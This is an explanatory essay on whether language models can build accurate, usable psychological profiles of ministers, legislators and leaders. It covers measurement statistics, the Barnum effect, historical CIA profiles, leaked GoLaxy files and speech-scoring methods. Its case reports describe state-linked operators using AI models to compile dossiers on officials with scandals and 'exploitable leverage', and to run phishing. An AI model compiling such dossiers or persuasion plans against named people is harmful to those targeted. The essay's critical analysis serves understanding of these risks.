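# Can language models build usable psychological profiles of specific decision-makers? The evidence and how to test it

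## What a usable profile is and how its accuracy is measured

A remote profile is a description of a person's traits, beliefs and likely reactions, written without examining or interviewing them. Intelligence services have long produced such profiles of foreign leaders. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text, can now draft one in moments for any minister, legislator, central banker or chief executive with a public record. The draft will usually read well, but it may not be true, and even a true profile may not help anyone predict or influence the person.

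Take a finance minister. A model reads her speeches, interviews and votes and describes her as cautious, proud and quick to take offence. Between that public record and any influence over her lies a chain:

1. Public material: the speeches, interviews, votes and press coverage that the model works from.
2. Inferred traits: what the model concludes about her character and beliefs.
3. Predicted decisions: what someone with those traits would do in her position.
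4. A persuasion plan: the arguments, messenger, order and timing most likely to move her.
5. The effect: what she does that she would not otherwise have done.

A profile can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A model may correctly infer a legislator's temperament but mispredict her vote because her party had already settled it. It may predict the vote correctly without showing how to change it. A message tailored to her may work, but only because it would have worked on any of her colleagues. Experimenters test for this by sending some people a message written for somebody else's profile. Evidence that models infer traits well therefore does not show that they persuade well, and a persuasive message does not prove that the profile behind it was accurate.

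A usable profile must be true, and it must also let its user predict the minister's actions better than a stranger who knows only her party, her office and her past positions. Such a stranger can already predict a good deal of what she will do.

### Traits, reliability and validity

Most personality research uses the Big Five dimensions: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and consideration for others) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, so calling the minister anxious means little unless the reader knows how anxious she is compared with other people.

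Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same person agree. Validity is whether those measurements capture what they are meant to capture. Researchers test validity by comparing the measurements with a criterion, which is an independent measure. They usually express the match as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relation and 1 when an increase in one always comes with a proportional increase in the other.

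A measure can be very reliable but barely valid, so an analyst who asks a model for the same profile three times and gets the same answer has learned only that the model is consistent. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave four models transcripts of interviews with American adults who had also filled in a ten-question Big Five form. They ran one of the models, GPT-4.1-Mini, three times on the same fifty transcripts, and its conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00, the maximum. But those scores correlated at only 0.25 with the people's own, and no model did better on any of the five traits. The form may explain part of the gap, since two questions per trait give an imprecise measure. Other models and texts have also produced better results. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing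 personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found that scores from seven commercial models matched self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do.

Incremental validity is the accuracy that a profile adds beyond a simpler predictor. PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024) reports that machine-inferred personality scores showed some promise of predicting college students' grades and social adjustment beyond what the students' own questionnaires predicted. For a politician, the simpler predictor is party and office, which is a strong baseline.

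An invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose party position correlates at 0.8 with how legislators vote on some group of bills, and a personality profile correlates with the votes at 0.5, which looks respectable. Suppose also that profile and party correlate with each other at 0.6, since people of similar temperament tend to join the same party. The standard formula for two predictors together is

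R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a and b are the two predictors' correlations with the votes and c is their correlation with each other. Here R comes to 0.80, the same as for party alone. The profile is valid and adds nothing. Had it been unrelated to party, the combined figure would have been 0.94.

Language models may be especially prone to this overlap. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports experiments in which models received a person's age, education, region and occupation and had to match that person's values. The extra information pulled the models' answers towards the middle of the group, which improved the fit to group averages but did not capture the individual any better. A profile of the minister built this way would in effect describe finance ministers from her party.

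### What to check a politician's profile against

For ordinary people the usual criteria are the person's own questionnaire, ratings by acquaintances, and later behaviour. All three are worse for politicians.

Few politicians fill in personality questionnaires, and those who do tend to give flattering answers. In *House of Cards or West Wing?*, 239 candidates for the Danish parliament took a six-trait personality test. They rated themselves much higher than ordinary citizens did on Honesty-Humility, and higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Politics may attract people with these traits, but politicians may also exaggerate them. In *Personalities of politicians and voters*, Caprara, Barbaranelli and colleagues (2003) found that 103 Italian politicians scored higher than 4,578 other people on Social Desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look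 good.

Uniform flattery would do limited harm, because if every candidate added half a point to their own score, their order and any correlations would stay the same. It is more harmful when some people flatter themselves more than others. In the Danish sample, candidates who were more experienced, female or more right-wing rated themselves higher on Honesty-Humility, and nobody can tell from the questionnaire alone whether they have more of it or rate themselves more generously.

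Friends, staff and former colleagues know more, but researchers can seldom reach them, and those willing to talk may be biased by loyalty or a grudge. *Personality on the Hill* instead uses expert ratings of US senators' Big Five traits. Experts who know a senator mainly from public coverage draw on the same material as the model, so the two may agree because both reflect the senator's reputation. If the person is famous, the model may simply reproduce other people's judgments from its training text instead of inferring anything. Methods that score a leader's own words, such as Leadership Trait Analysis, don't rely on those judgments, but their results still need to be checked against something.

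That leaves behaviour, which is public and is what users of a profile care about most. But behaviour depends on much besides psychology. Legislators take instructions from party whips, central bankers have legal mandates, and chief executives answer to boards. A cautious minister and a reckless one from the same party will often cast the same vote. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that a profile is accurate, nor does an incorrect one prove that it is wrong.

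### Reading a correlation

Correlations are hard to picture, but there is a way to turn one into a percentage. If two measures both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve (and do so jointly), the chance that they put a person on the same side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note by Karl Wuensch, credits this use of it to the psychologist William Dunlap and illustrates it with heights. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at 0.40, so a man of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. A coin would give 50%.

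The formula comes from geometry. If both measures are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the second can be written as r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. When the first measure is plotted against the noise, the points scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. Points above average on the first measure fill one half of the plot, and points above average on the second fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle whose cosine is r. The measures disagree only in the two wedges between the dividing lines, which take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The remaining share, where they agree, is the expression above.

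The same set-up gives the uncertainty about one person. If a profile puts the minister at the 84th percentile for some trait, the last column of the table below gives the range that would contain her standing on the criterion 95 times in 100.

| Correlation | Chance of the same side of average | Likely range for one person placed at the 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 3rd to 98th percentile |
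| 0.3 | 60% | 6th to 98th percentile |
| 0.5 | 67% | 12th to 99th percentile |
| 0.8 | 80% | 35th to 98th percentile |

At a correlation of 0.3, the profile has ruled out almost nothing about her, though this is a good result by the standards of psychology. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call an effect of that size large and warn that figures of 0.40 or more are likely to be gross overestimates. They give correlations of 0.44 between height and weight in American adults and 0.14 for the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain. They also object to squaring 0.30 and concluding that a trait explains "only 9%" of the variation, because squaring changes the units and makes useful effects look trivial. One display they discuss converts 0.30 into 65 successes against 35. This is higher than the 60% for graded scores because the conversion assumes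 yes-or-no variables that split evenly.

Both readings are right, for different users. Someone who sends messages to a million voters can benefit from a correlation of 0.2, because each miss does little harm and the successes add up. Someone predicting one decision by one minister has no other predictions to offset a miss. Funder and Ozer argue that small effects accumulate over many events, and a profile might prove useful over fifty decisions by the same person. But this works only if the errors are independent, and a profile that is wrong about the minister's temper will be wrong about it in all fifty decisions.

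Profiles also tend to make extreme claims, such as that a leader is unusually vindictive or exceptionally patient. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) extends the calculation to cut-offs other than the average. Its example uses two American aptitude tests, one for college entrance and one for the military, which correlate at 0.767, far more closely than most personality measures do. A candidate who scores at least a little above average on the college test has an 83% chance of scoring in the top half on the military test, but a 43% chance of scoring in the top fifth.

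Errors also compound when a model estimates a trait and then uses it to predict a decision. Suppose the model's estimate correlates at 0.5 with the true trait, and the trait correlates at 0.3 with some kind of decision. If the estimate is related to the decision only through the trait, the two correlations multiply to 0.15, which gives a 55% chance of correctly predicting whether the decision falls above or below average. A model may do better by drawing on something other than personality, such as what a minister said about the same issue last year, but anyone could use that public record without a profile.

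### Why vague profiles feel accurate

Psychologists distrust recognition as evidence that a profile is accurate, although a reader who has followed the minister for years may recognise her in one at once and naturally count this as confirmation. This distrust dates back to Forer (1949), who described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* a trick he had played on his introductory psychology class.

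Bertram Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions and promised each of them a personality sketch. A week later, each student received a sketch with their own name on it, but every sketch contained the same thirteen statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The students then rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was 4.26, and 34 students gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true. They rated the questionnaire even more highly, with only one student giving it less than a 4, although it had played no part in the sketch.

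Thirty-eight of the 39 students said that they were self-critical, and presumably they were, but a statement that is true of nearly everyone cannot distinguish one person from another. Forer pointed out that people differ in the relative strength of their traits, and that someone reading about themselves has no scale on which to judge that strength. The psychologist Paul Meehl later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

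The Barnum effect still occurs. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a fake test online before their first course on measurement. Of these, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

People are no more sceptical of a description when they think an AI wrote it. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing and attributed them to an AI, astrology or personality psychology. People rated the validity of the favourable predictions attributed to AI at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale. They rated the astrological ones 0.66 points lower and those from personality psychology about the same as the AI's. Whether the predictions were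 favourable mattered more than their source, as people who received unfavourable ones rated them 1.19 points lower. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studies Chinese social media users who ask DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, many of whom call it highly, even "scarily", accurate. It attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to selective memory, as users remember an apparent hit, such as a childhood change of school, and forget the misses.

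In all these experiments, people judged descriptions of themselves. The experiments do not measure how far the effect extends to an analyst reading about a minister. There is reason to expect that it does extend, because the analyst's picture of the minister probably comes from the same coverage that the model learned from. A profile that repeats this coverage will seem accurate to the analyst whether or not the coverage is right.

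Specific detail doesn't guarantee that a profile is accurate either. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model then classified the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond the evidence, more often through pure invention than stereotype. The rate was lowest, at 27%, for concrete requests such as the gift, and reached 59% for the apartment. These figures include unsupported claims that happened to be right, and some of the tasks could hardly be done without guessing. Asking the models to audit themselves did not help in choosing between them, because those that reported the least over-reach tended to commit the most, although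 that pattern is tentative with only twelve models.

Forer wanted a harder test, in which the predictions differ between clients and the psychologist checks them separately for each one. For the minister, a researcher could write down claims that would be false of most of her colleagues and wait to see whether they prove true of her. The researcher could also remove the names from a set of profiles and ask people who have worked with her to pick out hers. Asking readers whether they recognise her in a profile with her name at the top is not a test, because they might have recognised her in any of the others.

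## Case reports from intelligence services, hackers and influence firms

No intelligence service has published the kind of test that Forer wanted for its profiles of foreign leaders. The public record consists of anecdotes in which someone describes a leader, something happens, and someone judges whether the description helped. The best-known American cases run from 1943 to 2008, and cases involving machine-made profiles begin in the 2020s.

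### Hitler and Camp David

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, commissioned the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to study Adolf Hitler. Langer and his colleagues searched the published material and interviewed people in North America who had known Hitler. Langer described eight ways Hitler's career might end, including assassination, insanity, capture and an army revolt. He judged suicide the most plausible, and Hitler shot himself in April 1945.

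Langer deserves some credit for putting his prediction of Hitler's suicide in writing two years ahead. But he also noted that Hitler had often threatened to kill himself, so a reader who knew only about the threats and the course of the war could have made the same guess. The study's distinctive feature was its Freudian analysis, which includes claims about Hitler's sexual life that rest on hearsay. There is also no clear sign that the study changed an Allied decision. The main person to vouch for its value was Langer himself, who published it as a book in 1972, when the outcome was already known.

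The evidence on the CIA's profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat comes from a much better source. In August 1978, while preparing to host the Israeli prime minister and the Egyptian president at Camp David, President Jimmy Carter told CIA analysts that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat." *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes what they gave him. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, was the founding director of the agency's profiling unit. The unit updated its 1977 studies of both men and added a paper on how differently they thought.

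For Sadat, the unit used classified reports and published biographies, but Post found the recollections of officials who had dealt with Sadat in person most useful. They said he was absorbed by his place in history and hated detail. Few American officials knew Begin, so the unit relied heavily on his two autobiographical books, in which he describes arguing with his Soviet jailers over points of Soviet law.

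The analysts concluded that Sadat would give way on tactics if he believed he would reach his larger goals. They titled the 1978 update "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex" and suggested that negotiators could use his concern with history as leverage. They were more pessimistic about Begin. In their first study they had left open whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could compromise at all, and in the update they stressed his growing rigidity.

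The two leaders reached an agreement after thirteen days and signed a peace treaty the following year. Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. At a conference in 2013, he again said the agency's documents had helped prepare him, according to AP's *CIA declassifies Camp David Accords intelligence* (2013).

This is stronger testimony than Langer's, because it comes from the person who used the profiles and then spent nearly two weeks with both subjects. As with any such recognition, though, the profiles may have shaped how Carter saw the two men, because he had read them first. Sadat's profile also matched events better than Begin's. Sadat made concessions, as the analysts expected, but Begin, whose rigidity they had stressed, agreed to return the whole of the Sinai peninsula to Egypt and to let his parliament vote on removing the Israeli settlements there. Post explains that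 the special circumstances of Camp David temporarily narrowed the differences between the two men, but the same differences would also have explained a collapse of the talks.

The advice on handling the two men is just as hard to evaluate. At a CIA dinner that spring, one senior official had argued that they were too different ever to be in the same room. Carter did keep them apart for most of the summit and carried proposals between them, but only after their first meetings had gone badly. He would have learned from those meetings to keep them apart, even without a profile.

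Politics could also explain Sadat's behaviour. In the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), the agency historian Matthew Penney puts Carter's own commitment first among the causes of the agreement. He also quotes a 1977 intelligence estimate that Egypt's domestic troubles were pushing Sadat towards rapid progress in negotiations. An analyst who knew about Egypt's economy and its restless army, but had no view on Sadat's vanity, could have predicted that he would make a deal. Carter also received political profiles from another CIA office, and there is no record of which papers gave him information that was missing from the others.

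Penney's essay also describes a case in which American analysts understood a leader's motives well but failed to predict his decision. In May 1973 they recognised that Sadat might gain politically from attacking Israeli-held territory even if he lost the battle, but they did not predict the war he started that October.

### Saddam Hussein, Aristide and Putin

Post later left the CIA and profiled Saddam Hussein in public. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he described Saddam to two committees of the US House of Representatives, working from Saddam's life history, speeches and past decisions. Post called him a calculating politician with a grandiose view of himself, surrounded by people afraid to bring him bad news. Many commentators at the time were calling Saddam a madman. Saddam had reversed himself before, most recently by handing back to Iran what he had gained in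 eight years of war. Post concluded that Saddam might leave Kuwait if he believed he would lose power by staying and if he had a way to save face, but that he would be very dangerous if cornered.

Saddam stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove his army out in February 1991. It is impossible to say whether this counts against the profile, because a defender can reply that he never saw the danger or never had a way out. If he had withdrawn, the profile would have looked right. Scoring the prediction would have required a written definition of "a way out" in advance. The claim that Saddam was no martyr held up better, since he accepted a ceasefire and kept power for another twelve years. A conditional forecast can also be good advice, because it points to what a negotiator should offer. But the main advocate for this profile is again the man who wrote it.

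The CIA's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide influenced the people who read it more than it influenced Aristide. Haitians elected Aristide, a Catholic priest, as president in 1990, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. In October 1993, while President Bill Clinton was trying to restore him, CIA officials briefed members of Congress on an assessment that described him as mentally unstable and cited psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal. Opponents of Clinton's policy soon made this public. Aristide denied it, and reporters who asked the hospital were told it had no record of him as a patient.

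American troops brought Aristide back in 1994, and he handed over to an elected successor in 1996. He won the presidency again in 2000 and left the country in 2004 during an armed revolt, with critics accusing him of relying on violent gangs. The profile gave no time frame for "unstable", so its defenders can cite his second presidency and sceptics can cite his first. The hospital stay was the only claim that outsiders could check quickly, and it failed that check.

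The least testable case concerns Vladimir Putin. In 2008 Brenda Connors of the US Naval War College wrote a study of him for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank, based largely on video of how he moves. The study attributed some of his behaviour to Asperger's syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, but conceded that nobody could confirm this without a brain scan. When *USA Today* obtained the study in 2015, the Pentagon said it had never reached the defence secretary. Stephen Porges, a neuroscientist whose opinion Connors had used, told the newspaper he had never seen the finished study and would not say that Putin had Asperger's.

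The diagnosis can't be checked against an independent examination of Putin, because none exists. Even a correct diagnosis would be of little use in predicting his decisions, since people who share it behave very differently and it is irrelevant to whether a president will invade a neighbour.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

The CIA now does part of this work with a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The agency had developed it over the previous two years. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, called it "a fantastic example" of an app that the agency could deploy more cheaply and quickly.

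That is praise for how the agency acquires software. The report gives no figures on how often a virtual leader answers as the real one would, and no example of a decision that the tool informed. Academics who simulate presidents at least compare the results with what the presidents did. The conversational format may also worsen the recognition problem. An analyst who hears a familiar phrase from a virtual president may trust its forecast more, although imitating a politician's style is much easier than predicting a choice.

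### GoLaxy's files

GoLaxy, a Beijing data firm founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has collected information on politicians on a far larger scale. In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, apparently leaked by an unhappy employee. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the company claims in these documents to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures.

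Reports disagree about whom the American files cover. The New York Times found only Republicans among the representatives listed, but thought that the firm had probably collected data on Democrats too. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports at least 117 Republicans. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab describes a template for monitoring US elections that covers every member of the 117th Congress and more than 4,000 political figures. That Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, had 535 voting members. The repeated 117 suggests that someone mistook the number of a Congress for a headcount, or the reverse. Axios repeated the 117 figure in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, but could not verify the documents because they were not yet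 public. Vanderbilt has since released them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can now check them.

Neither count measures how much the firm knows about each person, and the New York Times could not tell from the documents how detailed the American data were. More is known about GoLaxy's 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that they include each politician's party, past jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, along with a short biography.

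Nothing on that list is psychological. It is close to what a stranger could learn about the finance minister from an encyclopedia, so on its own it is not a usable profile. GoLaxy may do psychological profiling elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported earlier that the firm analyses the psychological tendencies, values and dialect of influential people online. The stated purpose is to create fictional characters with similar traits, which requires imitating real people convincingly but not predicting what they will do.

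Much of the archive is about sorting people into groups. One project aimed to gather at least 50,000 news articles and divide the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral ones, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. This would help a propagandist decide whom to attack and whom to win over, but a person's public statements on China would usually be enough to assign them to a group.

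GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told the New York Times that it had built no bot network and done no psychological profiling, and that it relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect data on US officials. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website, which weakens its credibility. But the documents are not neutral either, because some are pitch material, apparently for senior figures at the academy, and a firm that sells influence has an incentive to exaggerate. Most of the documents with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are probably weak evidence of what a current language model adds.

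The known results are modest. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policy, which the government later abandoned under public pressure. It recommended divisive messages before Taiwan's 2024 election, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort worked. The party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but came out weaker. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that monitor and steer public opinion, most of them for domestic clients, and reports that the fake accounts researchers found in its files were at an early stage. Benson told Vanderbilt University (2025) that the old limits of cost, scale and labour on propaganda "no longer apply." He may well be right about production, but none of these episodes involves a message written for one politician that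 changed a decision.

### Hackers and influence operators

AI companies can see some of this work directly because the operators use their models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that government-backed groups were using its Gemini model to research high-value targets, identify decision-makers in the defence sector and work out who reports to whom. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* notes that several other AI companies have reported similar activity over the past two years.

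In these cases, hackers mostly use profiling to break into accounts. A North Korean group that impersonates corporate recruiters looked up technical jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. A Chinese group compiled information on specific people in Pakistan and later included similar targets there in a campaign, although Google saw no direct targeting resulting from the research. The clearest link between research and attack involves a group of unknown origin, which used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials and shortly afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages meant to steal access).

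That connects research to action, but the action needs little psychology. To get the minister to open a file, a hacker may need only her job title and a plausible sender, which is a different task from persuading her to change her budget. Google does not report how many targets fell for the messages, or whether generic ones would have worked as well, a question for phishing experiments. It had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" from either government-backed hackers or influence operators.

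Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases closer to the profiling of decision-makers. One operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used the company's Claude models to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. The same operator compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Operators working for or on behalf of Iranian state propaganda bodies had databases of targets that named international officials. A China-based group produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia and on the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Each dossier noted the person's China-related activities, any scandals and exploitable leverage.

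Such a dossier can be useful without accurately describing the target's personality, because a scandal gives whoever holds the dossier power over a target of any temperament. The dossier may not even have to be true. Anthropic traced an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia to an Istanbul technology company, and the platform's operators had fabricated dossiers to spread false allegations against an opposition politician.

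The files in Anthropic's account that deal most with psychology are about people who may hold no office. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used about 52,000 archived messages to build what Anthropic calls psychographic dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran. Private conversations give a profiler more to work with than a minister's speeches do, so even if these dossiers were good, a profile built from a public record might not be.

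Anthropic could not confirm that the UAE-linked dossiers reached their intended readers. Most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. The company can see an operator prepare material on its platform, but it cannot see what happens to that material elsewhere, and banning the account prevents it from learning how the plan would have turned out. It also chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they do not show how common this kind of profiling is.

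### What case reports can establish

Case reports are good evidence of intent because the evidence comes from the people doing the profiling, often in material they did not expect outsiders to read. Carter asked for the Camp David profiles himself, and the UAE-linked operator named senior officials as the intended recipients in instructions to the model.

They also indicate how much labour profiling takes and at what scale it can be done. Post's unit surveyed its customers to decide which leaders to profile, and its first study of Begin took about two months. In April 1977 Carter had asked for a profile of Shimon Peres, who looked likely to become Israel's next prime minister, but Begin won the election when the analysts were midway through a first draft. With a language model, an agency could keep files on both men. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit, which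 once needed many teams of analysts, now works from a single office and uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The comparison is loose, because Post's analysts interviewed diplomats who knew Sadat, whereas much of the Chinese office's work was collecting and summarising online sources, which may produce less detailed profiles.

Case reports are weak evidence that profiles are accurate or have any effect, partly because of how the reports become public. The CIA presented its Camp David papers at Carter's presidential library, with Carter as the keynote speaker. An agency is unlikely to hold an event like that for a profile that misled a president. The Aristide profile became public because politicians were fighting over Haiti. Failures that caused no public embarrassment may still be unpublished.

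An agency that publicises only its successes can make guesswork look like skill. Suppose it writes twenty profiles and, for each one, picks its prediction at random from eight equally likely outcomes. The chance that at least one prediction is right is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%.

Vague wording makes an apparent hit even more likely. In a joking footnote, Post lists leaders who fell from power or died around the time his unit studied them. One was President Barrientos of Bolivia, who according to the unit "would likely burn himself out before his time." Shortly afterwards he flew his helicopter into a power line. A less scrupulous author could have claimed this as a successful prediction, but a coup, a heart attack or an early retirement would have fitted the wording equally well.

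Few cases allow a comparison between personality profiles and other kinds of analysis. Camp David could have, because one CIA office wrote about Begin's and Sadat's politics while another wrote about their personalities. If both offices had recorded predictions before the summit about what Begin would do with the Sinai settlements, historians could now compare them, though only for one negotiation.

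## Scoring leaders from their speeches

Political scientists have tried for decades to remove the analyst's intuition from profiling by counting words. Two people using the same transcripts and counting rules should reach the same score for a leader such as Begin or Sadat, and anyone who doubts the score can recount. Most of this work uses either Leadership Trait Analysis (LTA), developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, or operational code analysis. Ozkececi-Taner and Wehner (2025), in *The State of the Art in Foreign Policy Analysis*, still treat both as central to the study of how leaders shape foreign policy.

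Both methods assume that leaders' words reflect how they think, and that how they think affects what they do. Consistent counting proves neither.

### Leadership Trait Analysis

Hermann prefers interviews to speeches because a leader answering a question has little time to plan and no speechwriter. In her manual (2003), she asks for at least fifty answers of 100 words or more, from different periods, settings and subjects, so that no single crisis or audience dominates. The coder then scores seven traits, each as a ratio between 0 and 1. The averages in the table come from *Personality or role?* (Cuhadar, Kaarbo and colleagues, 2017) and cover 284 political leaders from around the world.

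| Trait | What it should capture | What the coder counts | Average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | How much influence leaders think they have over politics | Share of verbs in which the leader or their side takes action | 0.35 (0.05) |
| Need for power | Interest in gaining and keeping power | Share of verbs that show an attempt to control or influence others | 0.26 (0.05) |
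| Conceptual complexity | Seeing shades of grey | Words such as "possibility", as a share of these plus words such as "absolutely" | 0.59 (0.06) |
| Self-confidence | Sense of one's own importance and capacity | Share of "I", "me" and "my" in which the leader starts something, speaks with authority or receives praise | 0.36 (0.10) |
| Task focus | Solving problems rather than tending relationships | Words about getting things done, as a share of these plus words about people and cohesion | 0.63 (0.07) |
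| Distrust of others | Suspicion of people outside one's own group | Share of references to outsiders that express doubt or wariness | 0.13 (0.06) |
| In-group bias | Putting one's own group at the centre of politics | Share of references to the group that praise it or stress its strength or identity | 0.15 (0.05) |

Suppose the finance minister's interviews contain 180 words that mark complexity, such as "approximately" and "trend", and 220 that mark simplicity, such as "certainly" and "definitely". Her complexity score is 180 / (180 + 220) = 0.45.

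To interpret that number, the analyst has to compare it with a norm group, a set of other leaders scored in the same way. Against the 284 leaders in the table, the minister is 2.3 standard deviations below average, which puts her lower than about 99% of them if their scores follow a normal curve. But the 122 leaders in Hermann's 2003 manual averaged 0.45, which makes her exactly average by that norm. The two averages probably differ because the coding changed when software replaced hand-counting, not because leaders became so much subtler. An analyst who compares a score from one version of the method with a norm from another can therefore badly misjudge the minister, even if the counting is correct.

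The minister's interviews are also only a sample of what she might have said. If each of the 400 marked words were an independent draw, the standard error of her score would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 400) ≈ 0.025

and her long-run score would probably lie between 0.40 and 0.50. That is precise enough to place her below an average of 0.59, but it is less useful for comparing her with a colleague. Two leaders a full standard deviation apart differ by 0.06, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.035, so 400 marked words from each would often fail to tell them apart. With only 100 marked words, the error on one leader's score rises to 0.05, nearly as large as the spread among all leaders. The true errors are probably larger still, because words come in clusters. Someone who says "absolutely" once in an answer is likely to say it again.

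Hermann then combines the traits into types. She expects a leader who scores high on both belief in control and need for power to challenge constraints, and one who scores low on either to respect them. Complexity and self-confidence together indicate whether a leader is open to information. Adding the leader's motivation produces eight leadership styles, such as "collegial", "directive" and "evangelistic".

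### Operational code analysis

Operational code analysis scores a leader's beliefs from the verbs in their speeches. Nathan Leites introduced the operational code in the early 1950s to describe how the Soviet Politburo saw the world, and later researchers turned it into numerical scores for ten beliefs, five about the political world and five about the leader's own best methods. For each verb, the coder records who is acting and whether the action is cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing).

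Walker, Schafer and Lambert (2025), in *Individual Leaders and the State*, describe the indices that researchers use most. P-1 measures how friendly the leader thinks the political world is, based on the leader's statements about what other people do. I-1 measures how cooperative the leader's preferred approach is, based on the leader's statements about what they and their side do. Both run from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely cooperative).

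Suppose the minister makes 40 statements about others' actions, and 24 of them are positive. Her P-1 is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. If 24 of her 30 statements about her own side's actions are positive, her I-1 is 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60. She describes her own side as much more cooperative than the people she deals with. Most politicians presumably would, so here too the analyst needs a norm group.

With so few statements, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.3 for each score. Her I-1 is clearly positive, but her P-1 could be from about −0.10 to +0.50, so the analyst can't say whether she finds the world friendly or hostile.

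Another index, P-4, is the leader's share of all the actions described, which for the minister is 30 of 70 statements, or 0.43. Researchers interpret it as her belief in her own control over events. But a finance minister presenting a budget has to talk about what her ministry is doing, however much control she believes she has.

### Profiler Plus and PsyCL

For both methods, Profiler Plus, a program from Social Science Automation, finds the relevant words, uses rules to work out who is doing what to whom, and adds up the results. Researchers no longer have to train coders or settle disagreements between them. They still choose the texts, divide them into periods and pick the norm group, and each of these choices can change a profile.

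Automation made it possible to score many leaders. PsyCL (Psychological Characteristics of Leaders), a dataset that Mark Schafer and Joshua Lambert introduced in 2022, contains LTA and operational code data from over 54 million words of prepared and spontaneous speech. PsyCL's *Leaders* page has scores for 130 leaders from 34 countries, each with at least 4,000 words of text. According to PsyCL's *FAQ*, estimates from fewer words are unreliable.

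The full dataset holds raw counts for each speech, and users have to add these up before they calculate a score. If a short speech contains two complexity words and no simplicity words, it scores 1.00. If a long one contains 40 complexity words and 60 simplicity words, it scores 0.40. Averaging the two scores gives 0.70, which would suggest a remarkably subtle thinker, while pooling the words gives 42 out of 102, or 0.41.

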